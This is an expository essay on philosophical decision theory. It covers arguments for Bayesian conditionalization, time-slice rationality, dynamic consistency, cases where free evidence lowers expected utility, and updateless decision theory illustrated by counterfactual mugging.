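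In *Justifying Conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) use accuracy to compare plans for updating. They object that earlier justifications of conditionalization did not address whether it can reasonably be expected to lead to epistemically good outcomes. They prove that, under conditions they motivate independently, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, which here means accuracy.

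Conditional on a forecast of rain, Ada's credence in a wet day is 0.6. Relative to that credence, a new credence of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a new credence of 0.5 has one of 0.25. She thinks a forecast of rain has an even chance, so her plan adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to her expected penalty. The proof has the same form as Brown's, with new credences in place of acts. A plan's expected penalty is a sum with one term for each finding, and conditionalizing minimizes every term. Brown had to allow for ties, because different credences can lead to the same act. Ties for the minimum can't occur here, because under a strictly proper scoring rule only one new credence minimizes each term. The Ramsey-Good theorem also has a counterpart for accuracy. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with proving in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers expected accuracy.

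Greaves and Wallace evaluate a plan by the agent's own prior, and someone who questions that standard may want an argument that doesn't depend on it. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew offered one in 2020, extending a type of argument that James Joyce had used in 1998 to show that credences ought to be coherent. They add the inaccuracy of an agent's earlier credences to that of its later ones. They show that if the agent plans to depart from conditionalization, some other combination of prior and plan has lower total inaccuracy in every possible state of the world. No combination has this advantage over a coherent prior and a plan to update it by conditionalization.

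Ada has such a rival. Her prior is 0.3 for a forecast of rain and a wet day, 0.2 for a forecast of rain and a dry day, and 0.5 for a forecast of dry weather. The rival's prior is 0.267, 0.233 and 0.5 for the same possibilities. The rival also conditionalizes, so its credence in a wet day after a forecast of rain is 0.533. If the forecast is for dry weather, both become certain of the third possibility. The table adds up the squared errors for the three possibilities, before and after the forecast.

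| What happens | Ada | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain, wet day | 1.280 | 1.278 |
| Forecast of rain, dry day | 1.480 | 1.478 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 0.380 | 0.376 |

The rival does slightly better in every row, but it has a different prior as well as a different rule. Suppose that Ada's prior is fixed, because she already has it and cannot undo its errors. Moving to 0.6 after a forecast of rain is then better than moving to 0.5 if the day is wet (a squared error of 0.16 against 0.25) and worse if it is dry (0.36 against 0.25), so neither response dominates the other. The argument shows that the combination of Ada's prior and plan is flawed, but not which of them she should change. To conclude that she should change the plan, she has to rely on her prior again, as Greaves and Wallace do.

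An updateless agent can accept all of this. The accuracy arguments assess credences only as estimates of the truth, so the agent can conditionalize for the sake of accuracy without choosing acts by maximizing expected utility under its updated credences. The Dutch book doesn't force it to change how it chooses either, at least if it chooses all its bets together as one policy. It would notice that the three trades add up to a sure loss and would not make all of them.

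### From the plan to the later self

Now suppose Ada is persuaded and plans to move to 0.6. The forecast is for rain, but she finds that her credence is 0.5. By her new credence, the expected penalty is 0.25 for keeping 0.5 and 0.26 for moving to 0.6. Any proper scoring rule would favor keeping 0.5, because every coherent set of credences has the lowest expected penalty when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. The bookmaker's offer of $0.50 also looks fair to her. Nothing she can calculate from her present credences gives her a reason to return to the plan.

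The arguments show, at most, that she should have planned to conditionalize. Showing that she should now do it requires a further norm, such as that a rational agent carries out a plan that was rational to adopt, unless something comes up that the plan did not allow for.

Many people find that norm hard to deny, since there would be little point in making plans if rationality gave no reason to carry them out. But Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, finds that some forms of causal decision theory violate the related principle that an agent who can rationally choose a plan should also be able to carry it out rationally. They violate it even in simple problems where the agent learns nothing relevant between choices. Anyone who adopts this principle to complete the argument for conditionalizing must therefore reject those theories.

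Brian Hedden rejected the idea behind the norm in 2015. He holds that rationality consists in "believing and behaving sensibly, given your perspective on the world", and that this perspective is made up of your present mental states. Philosophers call this time-slice rationality, because it evaluates each momentary stage of a person separately. On this view, Ada's past credence of 0.6 can matter to what she should believe now only indirectly, if she remembers it and treats it as evidence. Hedden thinks her credences after the forecast should fit the evidence she then has, which in ordinary cases leads to much the same opinions as conditionalizing.

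In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to explain his scepticism about updateless decision theory and about Dutch books that extend over time. On this view, a person at different times is, in principle, no more a single decision-maker than several people are. DiGiovanni takes this to be a claim about what it means to do well. The fact that agents who keep to their plans end up richer on average will therefore not persuade him, because that average includes outcomes that the present stage of the person already knows it won't get.

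Schwarz defends norms that apply over time and thinks the worry about access to one's earlier credences rests on a misunderstanding. On his view, conditionalization is a norm on the process by which one state of mind develops into the next, and the earlier state matters because the process starts there. It doesn't require Ada to look up what she believed yesterday and adopt a revised version of it. In his simplest example, you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You should then think that one apple is left. He argues that we cannot explain why without some assumption about how your later state of mind should depend on your earlier one. He also imagines a creature stitched together from one-second segments of many different rational agents. Each segment would be coherent in itself, but we would not recognize the whole as an agent, let alone a rational one.

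In his most elaborate cases, following the present evidence has bizarre results. On Monday you know that you are an ordinary person who once went to school. By Saturday, an exact duplicate of your body and surroundings exists, with the same apparent memories as you. On a common view of evidence, yours no longer favours either possibility, so you should be undecided whether you are the original. Suppose that on Monday you paid $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if you went to school. On Saturday you will be glad to sell it for $0.60, losing $0.30 without having learned anything you didn't expect. Or suppose you were afraid that a lump in your neck was cancer. You could have someone make a hundred duplicates of you with benign lumps, and you would then become confident that you were a duplicate and that your own lump was harmless. Schwarz assumes that no rational person could escape bad news this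 way, and concludes that you should keep your earlier beliefs.

A defender of the time-slice view can reply, as Christensen did, that the loss only shows that Monday's self and Saturday's self disagree. The lump example is harder to answer this way, because the scheme already looks like self-deception on Monday, before the two selves disagree. Schwarz admits he has little hope of persuading someone who thinks considerations about change over time are irrelevant to what one should believe.

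Forgetting is a difficulty for any norm of this kind. Schwarz says that ideal agents never forget, though forgetting can be sensible for people with limited memories. In another of his cases, one of three chests contains a treasure. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone will reset your mind that night to the state it would have been in if you had found the chest empty. By Wednesday, your state of mind will be the same wherever the treasure is, so you can't follow a plan to remember what you saw. Schwarz favors the view that you should then have a credence of 1/3 in each chest, whatever you saw. He reaches it by reading norms on belief as partial instructions for building an agent. These instructions cover how the agent would respond to every observation it might make, so his approach comes close to assessing a policy.

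The missing norm, that rational agents must carry out the plans that were best beforehand, seems to apply to acts as much as to credences, and it would then require Alice to take the revenge she planned. Defenders of ordinary updating who accept the norm but not the revenge have to explain why the norm should cover only credences. Hedden and DiGiovanni reject the norm altogether, but they can then no longer use the Dutch book to show that a person who planned to conditionalize must do so.

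### Updating from dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Economists usually begin with an agent's preferences among acts and derive its probabilities from them. They ask what the agent's preferences must be after learning E, given its preferences before. If the agent maximizes expected utility, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, stated as conditions on preferences, are enough to determine its later preferences.

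- Dynamic consistency: if two acts have the same outcomes wherever E is false, the agent ranks them in the same way before and after learning E.
- Consequentialism: after learning E, the agent ranks acts only by their outcomes where E is true.

Ada compares two acts. The first yields a utility of 1 if E and H are both true, and 0 otherwise. The second yields x if E is true, and 0 otherwise, so the acts agree wherever E is false. Before the forecast, Ada prefers the first act if 0.3 is greater than 0.5x, that is, if x is below 0.6. Let q be her new credence in H after a forecast of rain. Under consequentialism, she then considers only what the acts yield if E is true, so she prefers the first if x is below q. Dynamic consistency requires the two thresholds to be equal, so q = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In general, q must be P(E and H) / P(E), which is the probability that conditionalizing prescribes.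 If she moved to 0.5 instead, then for x = 0.55 she would prefer the first act before the forecast and the second after it, which is the kind of reversal the bookmaker profited from.

This derivation assumes that Ada maximizes expected utility at both times. Ghirardato assumes less, and derives expected utility along with the rule for updating. To see how, suppose that two acts agree wherever E is false, and replace the outcome they share there with another. By consequentialism, the change cannot affect how the agent ranks the acts after learning E, so by dynamic consistency it cannot affect how the agent ranked them before. This is a form of the sure-thing principle, the central axiom in Savage's derivation of expected utility. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton had published a related result in 1993, in "Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian". Without assuming expected utility,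 they argued that if an agent's preferences are based on beliefs and remain dynamically consistent as information comes in, those beliefs must take the form of probabilities.

Some well-known preferences do not satisfy both conditions. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black, because they know the chance of red. They would also rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow, because they know that the chance of black or yellow is two in three. Economists call this dislike of unknown chances ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone draws a ball, tells you it isn't yellow, and lets you choose again between red and black. To remain dynamically consistent, you must choose red if yellow would have won you nothing, and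 black if yellow would have won you the prize. This violates consequentialism, because your choice then depends on what you would have won on yellow, which has been ruled out.

Galanis makes the general point that preferences sensitive to ambiguity must violate one condition or the other. Economists have explored both options. For one class of such preferences, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* identifies the only dynamically consistent rule among a large family of reweightings of Bayes' rule. Other economists require the two conditions only of preferences that ambiguity does not affect. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) cites a 2008 result by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci that an agent with a set of priors must then conditionalize each one separately.

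Wei Dai discussed Ghirardato's axioms in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, posted on LessWrong in November 2009, three months after his first post on updateless choice. According to the summary in *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he presented the axioms as necessary and sufficient for an agent to maximize expected utility with Bayesian updating. He pointed out that one of them fails in problems such as counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver, in which a driver cannot tell which of two exits he has reached. He saw this as a reason to look for an alternative to Bayesian updating, such as his own theory.

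In a postscript, Dai observed that the axioms do not even determine whether the agent rescales its probabilities. In the example where the umbrella keeps Ada completely dry, she could respond to a forecast of rain by keeping the joint probabilities instead of conditionalizing. These are 0.36 for rain with this forecast and 0.06 for a dry day with it. Taking the umbrella then scores 7 × 0.42 = 2.94, and leaving it scores 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. Both scores are 0.42 times what they would be if she had conditionalized, so she makes the same choice. The confidence of such an agent in each possibility would stay the same or fall, though by different proportions, and would never rise. Dai wondered why human beliefs don't work like this. The axioms constrain only what an agent chooses, so they imply little about its state of mind.

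An updateless agent keeps dynamic consistency by definition, in the sense that it always carries out its plan, but it gives up consequentialism. Adding a second thief, Carl, to Alice's example shows this. Bob could tell whether she was vengeful, which made the vengeful policy better. Carl can't tell, and steals with probability 0.5 either way, so the vengeful policy has an expected loss of 0.5 × 400 = 200 and the forgiving one a loss of only 50. After a theft, Alice's position is the same with both men. She has lost 100 and can lose another 300 by taking revenge. A consequentialist in the decision theorists' sense must therefore treat them alike. An updateless Alice takes revenge on Bob but not on Carl, because a vengeful policy makes only Bob less likely to steal.

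The formal version of dynamic consistency requires less than resolving to carry out one's plan. It applies only to acts that have the same outcomes wherever E is false. Alice has no such acts to compare when she deals with Bob, because how she would respond to a theft also affects the probability that none occurs. Counterfactual mugging has the same feature. An agent can therefore satisfy both axioms, conditionalize, maximize expected utility, and still abandon the plan it thought best. The axioms don't settle what to do in such a case.

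Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, treats this as a difference over which problems are fair tests of a decision theory. For an agent that updates, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves given the observations it actually makes. Updateless theories also accept problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent would have behaved given other observations.

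## Cases in which free evidence does harm

Savage thought it almost obvious that evidence could not lower expected utility. His reason, quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, was that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Ada could listen to the forecast and take her umbrella anyway. Philosophers have nevertheless found many counterexamples. In most of them this freedom helps little, because either looking has an effect that the agent can't undo, or the agent will no longer want to ignore what it has seen.

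### Evidence that changes the payoffs

The simplest of Schwarz's cases, Crime Novel, is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Suppose the biography is worth 6 to Ada, and the novel is worth 10 because of the suspense but only 3 if she already knows who the villain is. If she chooses now, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she first reads an accurate summary of the novel's plot, she will prefer the biography and get 6. Reading the summary takes no effort, but it leaves her 4 worse off.

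According to a reader of Schwarz's blog, reading a novel to find out who did it and reading it when you already know are two different acts. On that description the summary deprives Ada of the act that was worth 10, so it was never free. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theorem narrower than it looks. Schwarz shows that describing the evidence in more detail doesn't restore the proof. Ada learns who the villain is, and she also learns that she knows it, and her knowing it spoils the book. Every finding that includes this second fact is false if she doesn't look, so the findings don't cover all the states and therefore don't form a partition. He thinks the same is true of all realistic learning. We can ignore this complication when applying the theorem only if the agent's knowledge itself makes no difference to the payoffs.

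Payoffs can also change because other people react to what the agent knows. Wheeler takes an example from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook. Bruno chooses top or bottom, and Ada chooses left, middle or right. There are two equally likely states, and neither player knows which is actual. These are the payoffs in one state, with Bruno's first, in the version of the game most favorable to an informed Ada. In the other state, the middle and right columns are swapped.

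| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

If Ada doesn't know the state, left is her best choice whatever Bruno does, because middle and right each average only 0.75 against top and 1.5 against bottom. Bruno therefore plays bottom, and each gets 2. If Ada learns the state and Bruno knows that she has, she will play right in the state shown and middle in the other. Bruno knows she will never play left, so he plays top, and Ada gets 1.5 instead of the 2 she would have got by refusing the information.

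If she could learn the state in secret, Bruno would still play bottom and she would get 3. The information is worth 1 to her, but Bruno's knowing that she has it lowers her payoff by 1.5. Wheeler compares this to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which customers may refuse to buy because they know that the dealer can tell the bad cars from the good ones. A warranty can restore trade, and trade could also be restored if the dealer knew as little as the customers.

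Osborne believed that this kind of harm occurs only in games, because a lone decision-maker can ignore what they learn. In his game, Ada would be better off if she could convince Bruno that she would ignore the state, but he knows that she would gain by using it. A defender of the theorem can reasonably say that Ada has acquired a reputation for being informed as well as the information itself, and that the theorem covers only the information.

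### Evidence and predictions

That defence is harder to apply when someone has predicted the agent's choice. The right decision then depends on how one evaluates acts. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome of an act by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so an act can be rated higher because it is evidence of something good that the agent doesn't control. Causal decision theory instead holds fixed the agent's credences about whatever the act can't influence, such as a prediction already made.

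Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist takes both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

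In Newcomb Revelation, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how you would respond to this offer. Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more whatever you see, so even an evidential theorist will take both after looking. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty, so by evidential standards looking has an expected payoff of $11,000, compared with $990,000 for not looking. A causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she has no reason to avoid looking.

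Skyrms used the same offer to show that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory. The fault could lie with the theory, or the failure could arise because Savage's proof requires states that are independent of the acts. Schwarz replies that an evidential theorist can meet this requirement by taking the states to be "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate". He locates the error in the formula for the value of learning first, which weights each finding by the agent's present credence in it. If you are sure that you will decline to look and then take one box, you are also nearly sure that the box is full. The formula then gives looking a value of almost $1,001,000, although looking would be strong evidence that the box is empty.

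Schwarz directs two further cases at causal decision theory. In Rain, you can take a black or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, it put $1 in the black box. If it expected you not to, it put $2 in the white one. You think the two predictions equally likely, so by your present credences the white box is worth $1 and the black box $0.50. If you don't look, you take the white box. If you do look, you become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. The weather is irrelevant, and the harmful evidence is the fact that you looked. Maher's version of the theorem already excludes decisions to look that are evidence of this kind.

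Middle Knowledge is harder to exclude. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that one. Someone who saw her do it hands you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is correct. If you leave the note unread, you will take the box with the dollar in it. If you read it, you will take the box it names and can expect $0.90. Nobody has predicted whether you will read the note, and reading it doesn't change where the money is.

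Suppose you have no idea which box you would take. Each box then contains the dollar with probability 1/2. In the proof, the value of choosing now is the expected utility of the best act, which is $0.50, and the value of learning first is $0.90. The inequality holds, but the $0.50 is wrong, because you would take the box with the money and so choosing now is worth $1. The calculation in causal decision theory leaves this out because each box is evaluated separately. Skyrms had argued that the theorem holds in causal decision theory if the evidence affects neither the utilities of the consequences nor their chances, given an act and a state. This case appears to satisfy both conditions, and Schwarz concludes that Skyrms's argument is probably fallacious.

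The note doesn't change the boxes, the money or the available acts. A defender of the theorem can still say that it changes the choice itself, since the psychologist studied how you choose without evidence. But if the note isn't free because reading it makes you choose differently, then no useful evidence is free. Of Schwarz's four cases, this one comes closest to refuting the theorem rather than just restricting it, although it depends on a psychologist with remarkable insight.

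### Findings that overlap

The theorem also assumes that the things the agent might learn are mutually exclusive. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, challenge this with an example adapted from Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance you can tell the direction only to within one place. If the hand points at 52, you learn that it points at 51, 52 or 53, and if it points at 53, you learn that it points at 52, 53 or 54. These findings overlap and neither entails the other, so they don't satisfy Geanakoplos's weaker condition either.

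Someone offers you two bets at $0.60 each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number. Before looking, you think each bet is worth $0.50, so you decline both. If you look while the hand is at 53, two of the three numbers you can't rule out are even. Your credence in an even number rises to 2/3, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You can foresee this before looking, so you should refuse to look.

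You can't learn from a glance exactly what your evidence is. If you could, you could work out the answer, since only a hand at 53 gives you the evidence "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers disagree about whether you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. The disagreement is enough for their argument, because advice that is supposed to be a platitude shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception. The same trouble arises at suitable prices even if a glance makes you more confident of the middle number, as long as you give each neighbouring number a probability above 1/4.

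Ada can tell whether her forecast is for rain or for dry weather, so the example gives her no reason to avoid it. The example does restrict the theorem for creatures with inexact senses, including people.

### An agent that may not conditionalize

The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a "mindworm" that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he learns. The prisoner has reason to avoid evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary self-doubt can also give an agent reason to avoid evidence, even if the agent always conditionalizes.

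In an example from Neth, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. If she chooses now, she declines. She can instead see the first toss before choosing, but she thinks there is a probability ε that she will then commit the gambler's fallacy, for example by becoming 90 per cent confident of tails after seeing heads. In that case she would bet, and by her present credences the bet has an expected value of −$0.50. Seeing the first toss therefore has an expected value of −$ε/2, so she should choose without seeing it.

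The first toss was irrelevant in that case, but Neth has another in which it is informative. The coin may be biased, and Ann's credence that the second toss will match the first is 2/3. A modest bet wins or loses $1, and a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and conditionalizes, she makes the modest bet on a match, with an expected value of 1/3. If she overreacts, she makes the reckless one, which by her present credences has an expected value of −2. Seeing the toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. (Neth has the overreacting Ann become 90 per cent confident, but at exactly that figure the two bets tie, so she must be slightly more confident.)

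Neth thinks that a rational agent should have some doubt about whether it will conditionalize. Whether a mind will do so is an empirical question. People can have strokes, and psychologists have found that people often neglect base rates. An agent that gave failure a probability of zero and then conditionalized would keep it at zero whatever it learned. There are arguments for conditionalizing and for planning to conditionalize, but neither doing it nor planning to requires certainty that one will succeed. Neth uses the same idea to explain why people sometimes refuse medical tests and why teachers mark work without looking at the students' names. They may fear giving the information more weight than they now think it deserves.

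He also proves, more generally, that if an agent gives a positive probability to not conditionalizing, free evidence has negative expected value for that agent in some possible decision. The proof assumes that outcomes of every intermediate utility are available and that, given the evidence, the agent's lapses are unrelated to which act is best. The conclusion is weak, because free evidence can still have positive expected value for the same agent in other decisions. Suppose Ada can hear the 90 per cent forecast and thinks there is a probability ε that she has a mindworm. The forecast will gain her 1.34 if she has none and lose her 2.34 if she has one, so she should listen unless ε is above about 36 per cent.

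Neth concludes that rational agents are not always permitted to accept free information. Skyrms could answer that the change Ann fears violates his condition M, so she doesn't regard it as learning. This answer preserves the connection between learning and value, but Ann still can't see the toss without risking the fallacy. For agents like her, the value of evidence depends on how much they trust themselves. With the same assumption about lapses, Neth also proves that doubt about whether one will conditionalize never raises the value of evidence, so his argument does not weaken the case for conditionalizing.

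### Other theories of choice

Some agents reject free evidence without doubting themselves at all, because they do not maximize expected utility under a single prior.

An agent has imprecise probabilities if it represents its uncertainty by a set of priors. In an example Wheeler takes from Teddy Seidenfeld, an agent's priors for Germany winning the next World Cup range from 0.1 to 0.9. Let F be the proposition that either Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, F has a probability of 1/2 on every prior in the set. If the agent learns that the coin landed heads, F is true just when Germany wins, so its probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. After tails, F is true just when Germany doesn't win, and the range is the same. Learning the result therefore makes the agent less precise about F whichever way the coin lands, which statisticians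 call dilation.

The agent must either pay €0.50 or accept a bet that wins €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false. It chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility across its priors. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0 under every prior, so the agent accepts it. After the toss, the bet's lowest expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −€0.80, so the agent pays the €0.50. The agent can foresee that it will pay whichever way the coin lands, so it would rather not see the coin.

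Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem doesn't generalize to imprecise beliefs under any of the plausible decision theories for them, though the result depends partly on how an agent with imprecise beliefs handles a sequence of choices. In the World Cup case, the policy of accepting the bet whichever way the coin lands has an expected value of 0 on every prior, so an agent that could keep to this policy would lose nothing by looking at the coin. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that ignoring it avoids dilation.

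Single priors can cause trouble too if they are merely finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities need not sum to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose Ada and Bruno each receive a positive integer, drawn independently, and Ada's prior for each number is uniform, so that each integer has probability zero. By symmetry, she thinks there is an even chance that Bruno's number is larger. Once she sees her own number, however big it is, she becomes certain that Bruno's is larger, because only finitely many integers are not. Before looking, she would refuse to pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if his number is larger, but she knows she will buy it after looking. By her current credences, buying it has an expected loss of $0.10, so she should not look. The proof's first step fails here, because her prior of 1/2 is not the average of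 her possible later credences, all of which are 1. The case needs infinitely many possibilities, so it does not affect the theorem for finite problems.

Risk aversion can have a similar effect. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and you receive a prize in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

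In the Allais paradox, most people prefer A to B but D to C. No expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences, because the pairs differ only in the prize for 12–100, and both options in a pair give the same prize there. Ahmed and Salow suppose you can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, A has the same prizes as C, and B the same as D, so you must rank both pairs alike. In at least one pair you will therefore be willing to take the option you now reject, and the information brings no benefit to make up for this.

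Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits the Allais preferences. It starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a cautious Ada squares these probabilities, and the forecasters are right 85 per cent of the time. Without a forecast she takes the umbrella, which is worth 7. After a dry forecast her credence in a dry day is 0.895, so she leaves the umbrella, because leaving it is worth 0.895² × 10, or about 8.0. Before the forecast, she has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least 7 if she listens, and a 51 per cent chance of getting 10. Listening is therefore worth 0.94² × 7 + 0.51² × 3, or about 6.97. This is slightly less than 7, so she prefers not to hear the forecast, even though she would act on it if she did. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer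 would value listening at 8.11.

Many writers treat such results as objections to the theories that allow them. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that the only theory of rational choice they knew of that never permits paying to avoid free data was "Bayesian decision theory with a single countably-additive proper prior". According to Neth, Buchak herself regards the avoidance of evidence as a serious drawback of her theory. Ahmed and Salow reply that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Gathering a little evidence is a risk, because it can move one's credences away from the truth, and a theory that lets people avoid risks may let them avoid this one.

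Neth replies that expected utility theory sometimes requires the same behaviour, as it does of Ann. But Ann refuses because she fears she will depart from her own theory, while the cautious Ada refuses even though she is certain she will follow hers. One could therefore limit the ban on refusing free evidence to agents who are sure they will respond to it as their theory prescribes. Agents who maximize expected utility under a single countably additive prior would still satisfy this narrower requirement in the decisions the theorem covers, and the cautious Ada would not. But the narrower requirement is less obviously part of rationality than the old advice to look before you leap.

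### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing that advice with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to bet on heads or tails according to what the coin is made of. Ada's porter, who brings an umbrella exactly when the forecasters predict rain, would serve the same purpose.

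The proof uses the same comparison of constant and varying policies that supports the Ramsey-Good theorem. A device that can vary the act can also keep it the same, so it only adds options and can't make the best one worse. The argument requires only that the agent ranks the options consistently, and it doesn't involve updating or expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow need two more premises to get from Conditionality to the advice to look first. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question, which is false of the unmarked clock. The second is that a rational agent that learns the answer and then chooses will do what it would have arranged in advance. This premise fails for people with Allais preferences and for the cautious Ada, who would tell her porter to bring the umbrella whatever the forecast.

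In several of the other cases too, the harm comes from what the agent would do after learning the answer, or from the effect of knowing it, and making the act depend on the answer is harmless. Ann could safely leave a computer to make the modest bet on whichever side came up first. A friend who knew the plot could pick Ada's book without telling her who the villain was. The person with imprecise beliefs about the World Cup could arrange to accept the bet whichever way the coin landed. Updateless choice looks like a remedy because an updateless agent carries out such an arrangement without needing a device.

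But Conditionality also has exceptions. If Bruno knew that Ada had a device that could make her play depend on the state, he would expect it to choose middle or right and would play top, just as if she had looked. In Middle Knowledge, a causal theorist would set such a device to follow the note, because by her present credences that is worth $0.90 and each box is worth only $0.50. She would then miss out on the certain dollar she would have got without the device. Ahmed and Salow's proof assumes that adding options to a menu doesn't change the value of the old ones, and that having a menu is worth as much as its best option. Bruno's response violates the first assumption, and the psychologist's foresight violates the second.

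## Thought experiments in favour of updateless choice

Ada doesn't need the porter if she can do what she would have told him to do. In the umbrella example this makes no difference, because the act she would have arranged for each forecast is also the one she chooses after hearing it. The case for updateless choice rests on decisions in which the two acts differ.

### When updating and the best policy agree

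Suppose that Ada's policy has no effect on what she observes, and write u(w, π) for her payoff in state w if her policy is π. For now, the payoff may depend on the whole policy, including what it prescribes for observations she doesn't make. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) × u(w, π) = Σ_E P(E) × Σ_w P(w | E) × u(w, π).

The second expression only groups the states by the observation she makes in them. Now add a condition: her payoff after observing E depends only on the state and on the act she takes at E. The inner sum is then V(π(E) | E), the expected utility of that act under her updated probabilities, and

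EU(π) = Σ_E P(E) × V(π(E) | E).

As with the umbrella, Ada can maximize each term separately. A policy is therefore best exactly when it prescribes an act with the highest conditional expected utility at every observation with positive probability. An agent that updates and then maximizes chooses the same act, or one that ties with it.

Now suppose there are two observations, E and F, and the payoff at F also depends on what Ada would do at E:

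EU(π) = P(E) × V(π(E) | E) + P(F) × V(π(F), π(E) | F).

The act for E now appears in both terms. Once Ada has observed E and conditionalized, she assigns F probability zero and chooses by the first term alone. The best policy maximizes the sum, so it may prescribe an act that does worse at E but gains more at F. If the gain at F is too small, the two procedures still agree, even though the condition fails. The other assumption fails in Alice's dealings with Bob, because her policy affects the probability that he steals.

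### Counterfactual mugging

The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case that isolates this dependence. A predictor called Omega tells Ada that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have predicted whether she would pay on tails, and given her $10,000 if so. Ada knows that Omega is honest and reliable.

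| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the time she has to choose, only the tails column is still possible, and paying leaves her $100 poorer.

Nesov rules out the easy solutions. If Ada had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused, but she first hears of it after the toss. She will never meet the predictor again, so she can't gain from a reputation for paying. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Even if there are many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so winnings in other branches can't make up for her loss.

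The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is the better policy when 5,000 × (2r − 1) exceeds 50, or when r is above 0.505.

The predictor's method matters. If it runs a detailed simulation of Ada, she might wonder whether she is the simulated Ada. LessWrong's reference page notes that agents who reason this way can reach the updateless answer by ordinary updating. If a simulated Ada would care about the real one's money, she should pay if her credence that she is simulated exceeds 1/101. The case therefore tests updateless choice only if the predictor relies on something else, such as a thorough knowledge of psychology.

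### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first example when he introduced UDT, and Arbital credits Nesov as the theory's co-inventor. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the clearest definitions. It restates both of Dai's versions and leaves out nearly all the motivation.

The agent is an algorithm that receives an input x and returns an output y. A list of programs represents the worlds it cares about. Let h be one complete way in which all of these programs might run, and U(h) its utility. A function M(x, y, h) gives the probability that they would run in that way if the algorithm returned y on input x. In the first version, UDT1, the algorithm calculates

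EU_x(y) = Σ_h M(x, y, h) × U(h)

for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value. The input determines which output is being chosen, but it doesn't remove any history from the sum. When the input is a request for $100 after tails, the histories in which the coin lands heads keep their full weight, and M makes the $10,000 more probable in them if the output is to pay.

In the later version, UDT1.1, the algorithm compares whole mappings f from inputs to outputs:

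EU(f) = Σ_h M(f, h) × U(h).

It finds the best mapping, f\*, and returns f\*(x). The comparison doesn't use the input, so the algorithm only has to make it once.

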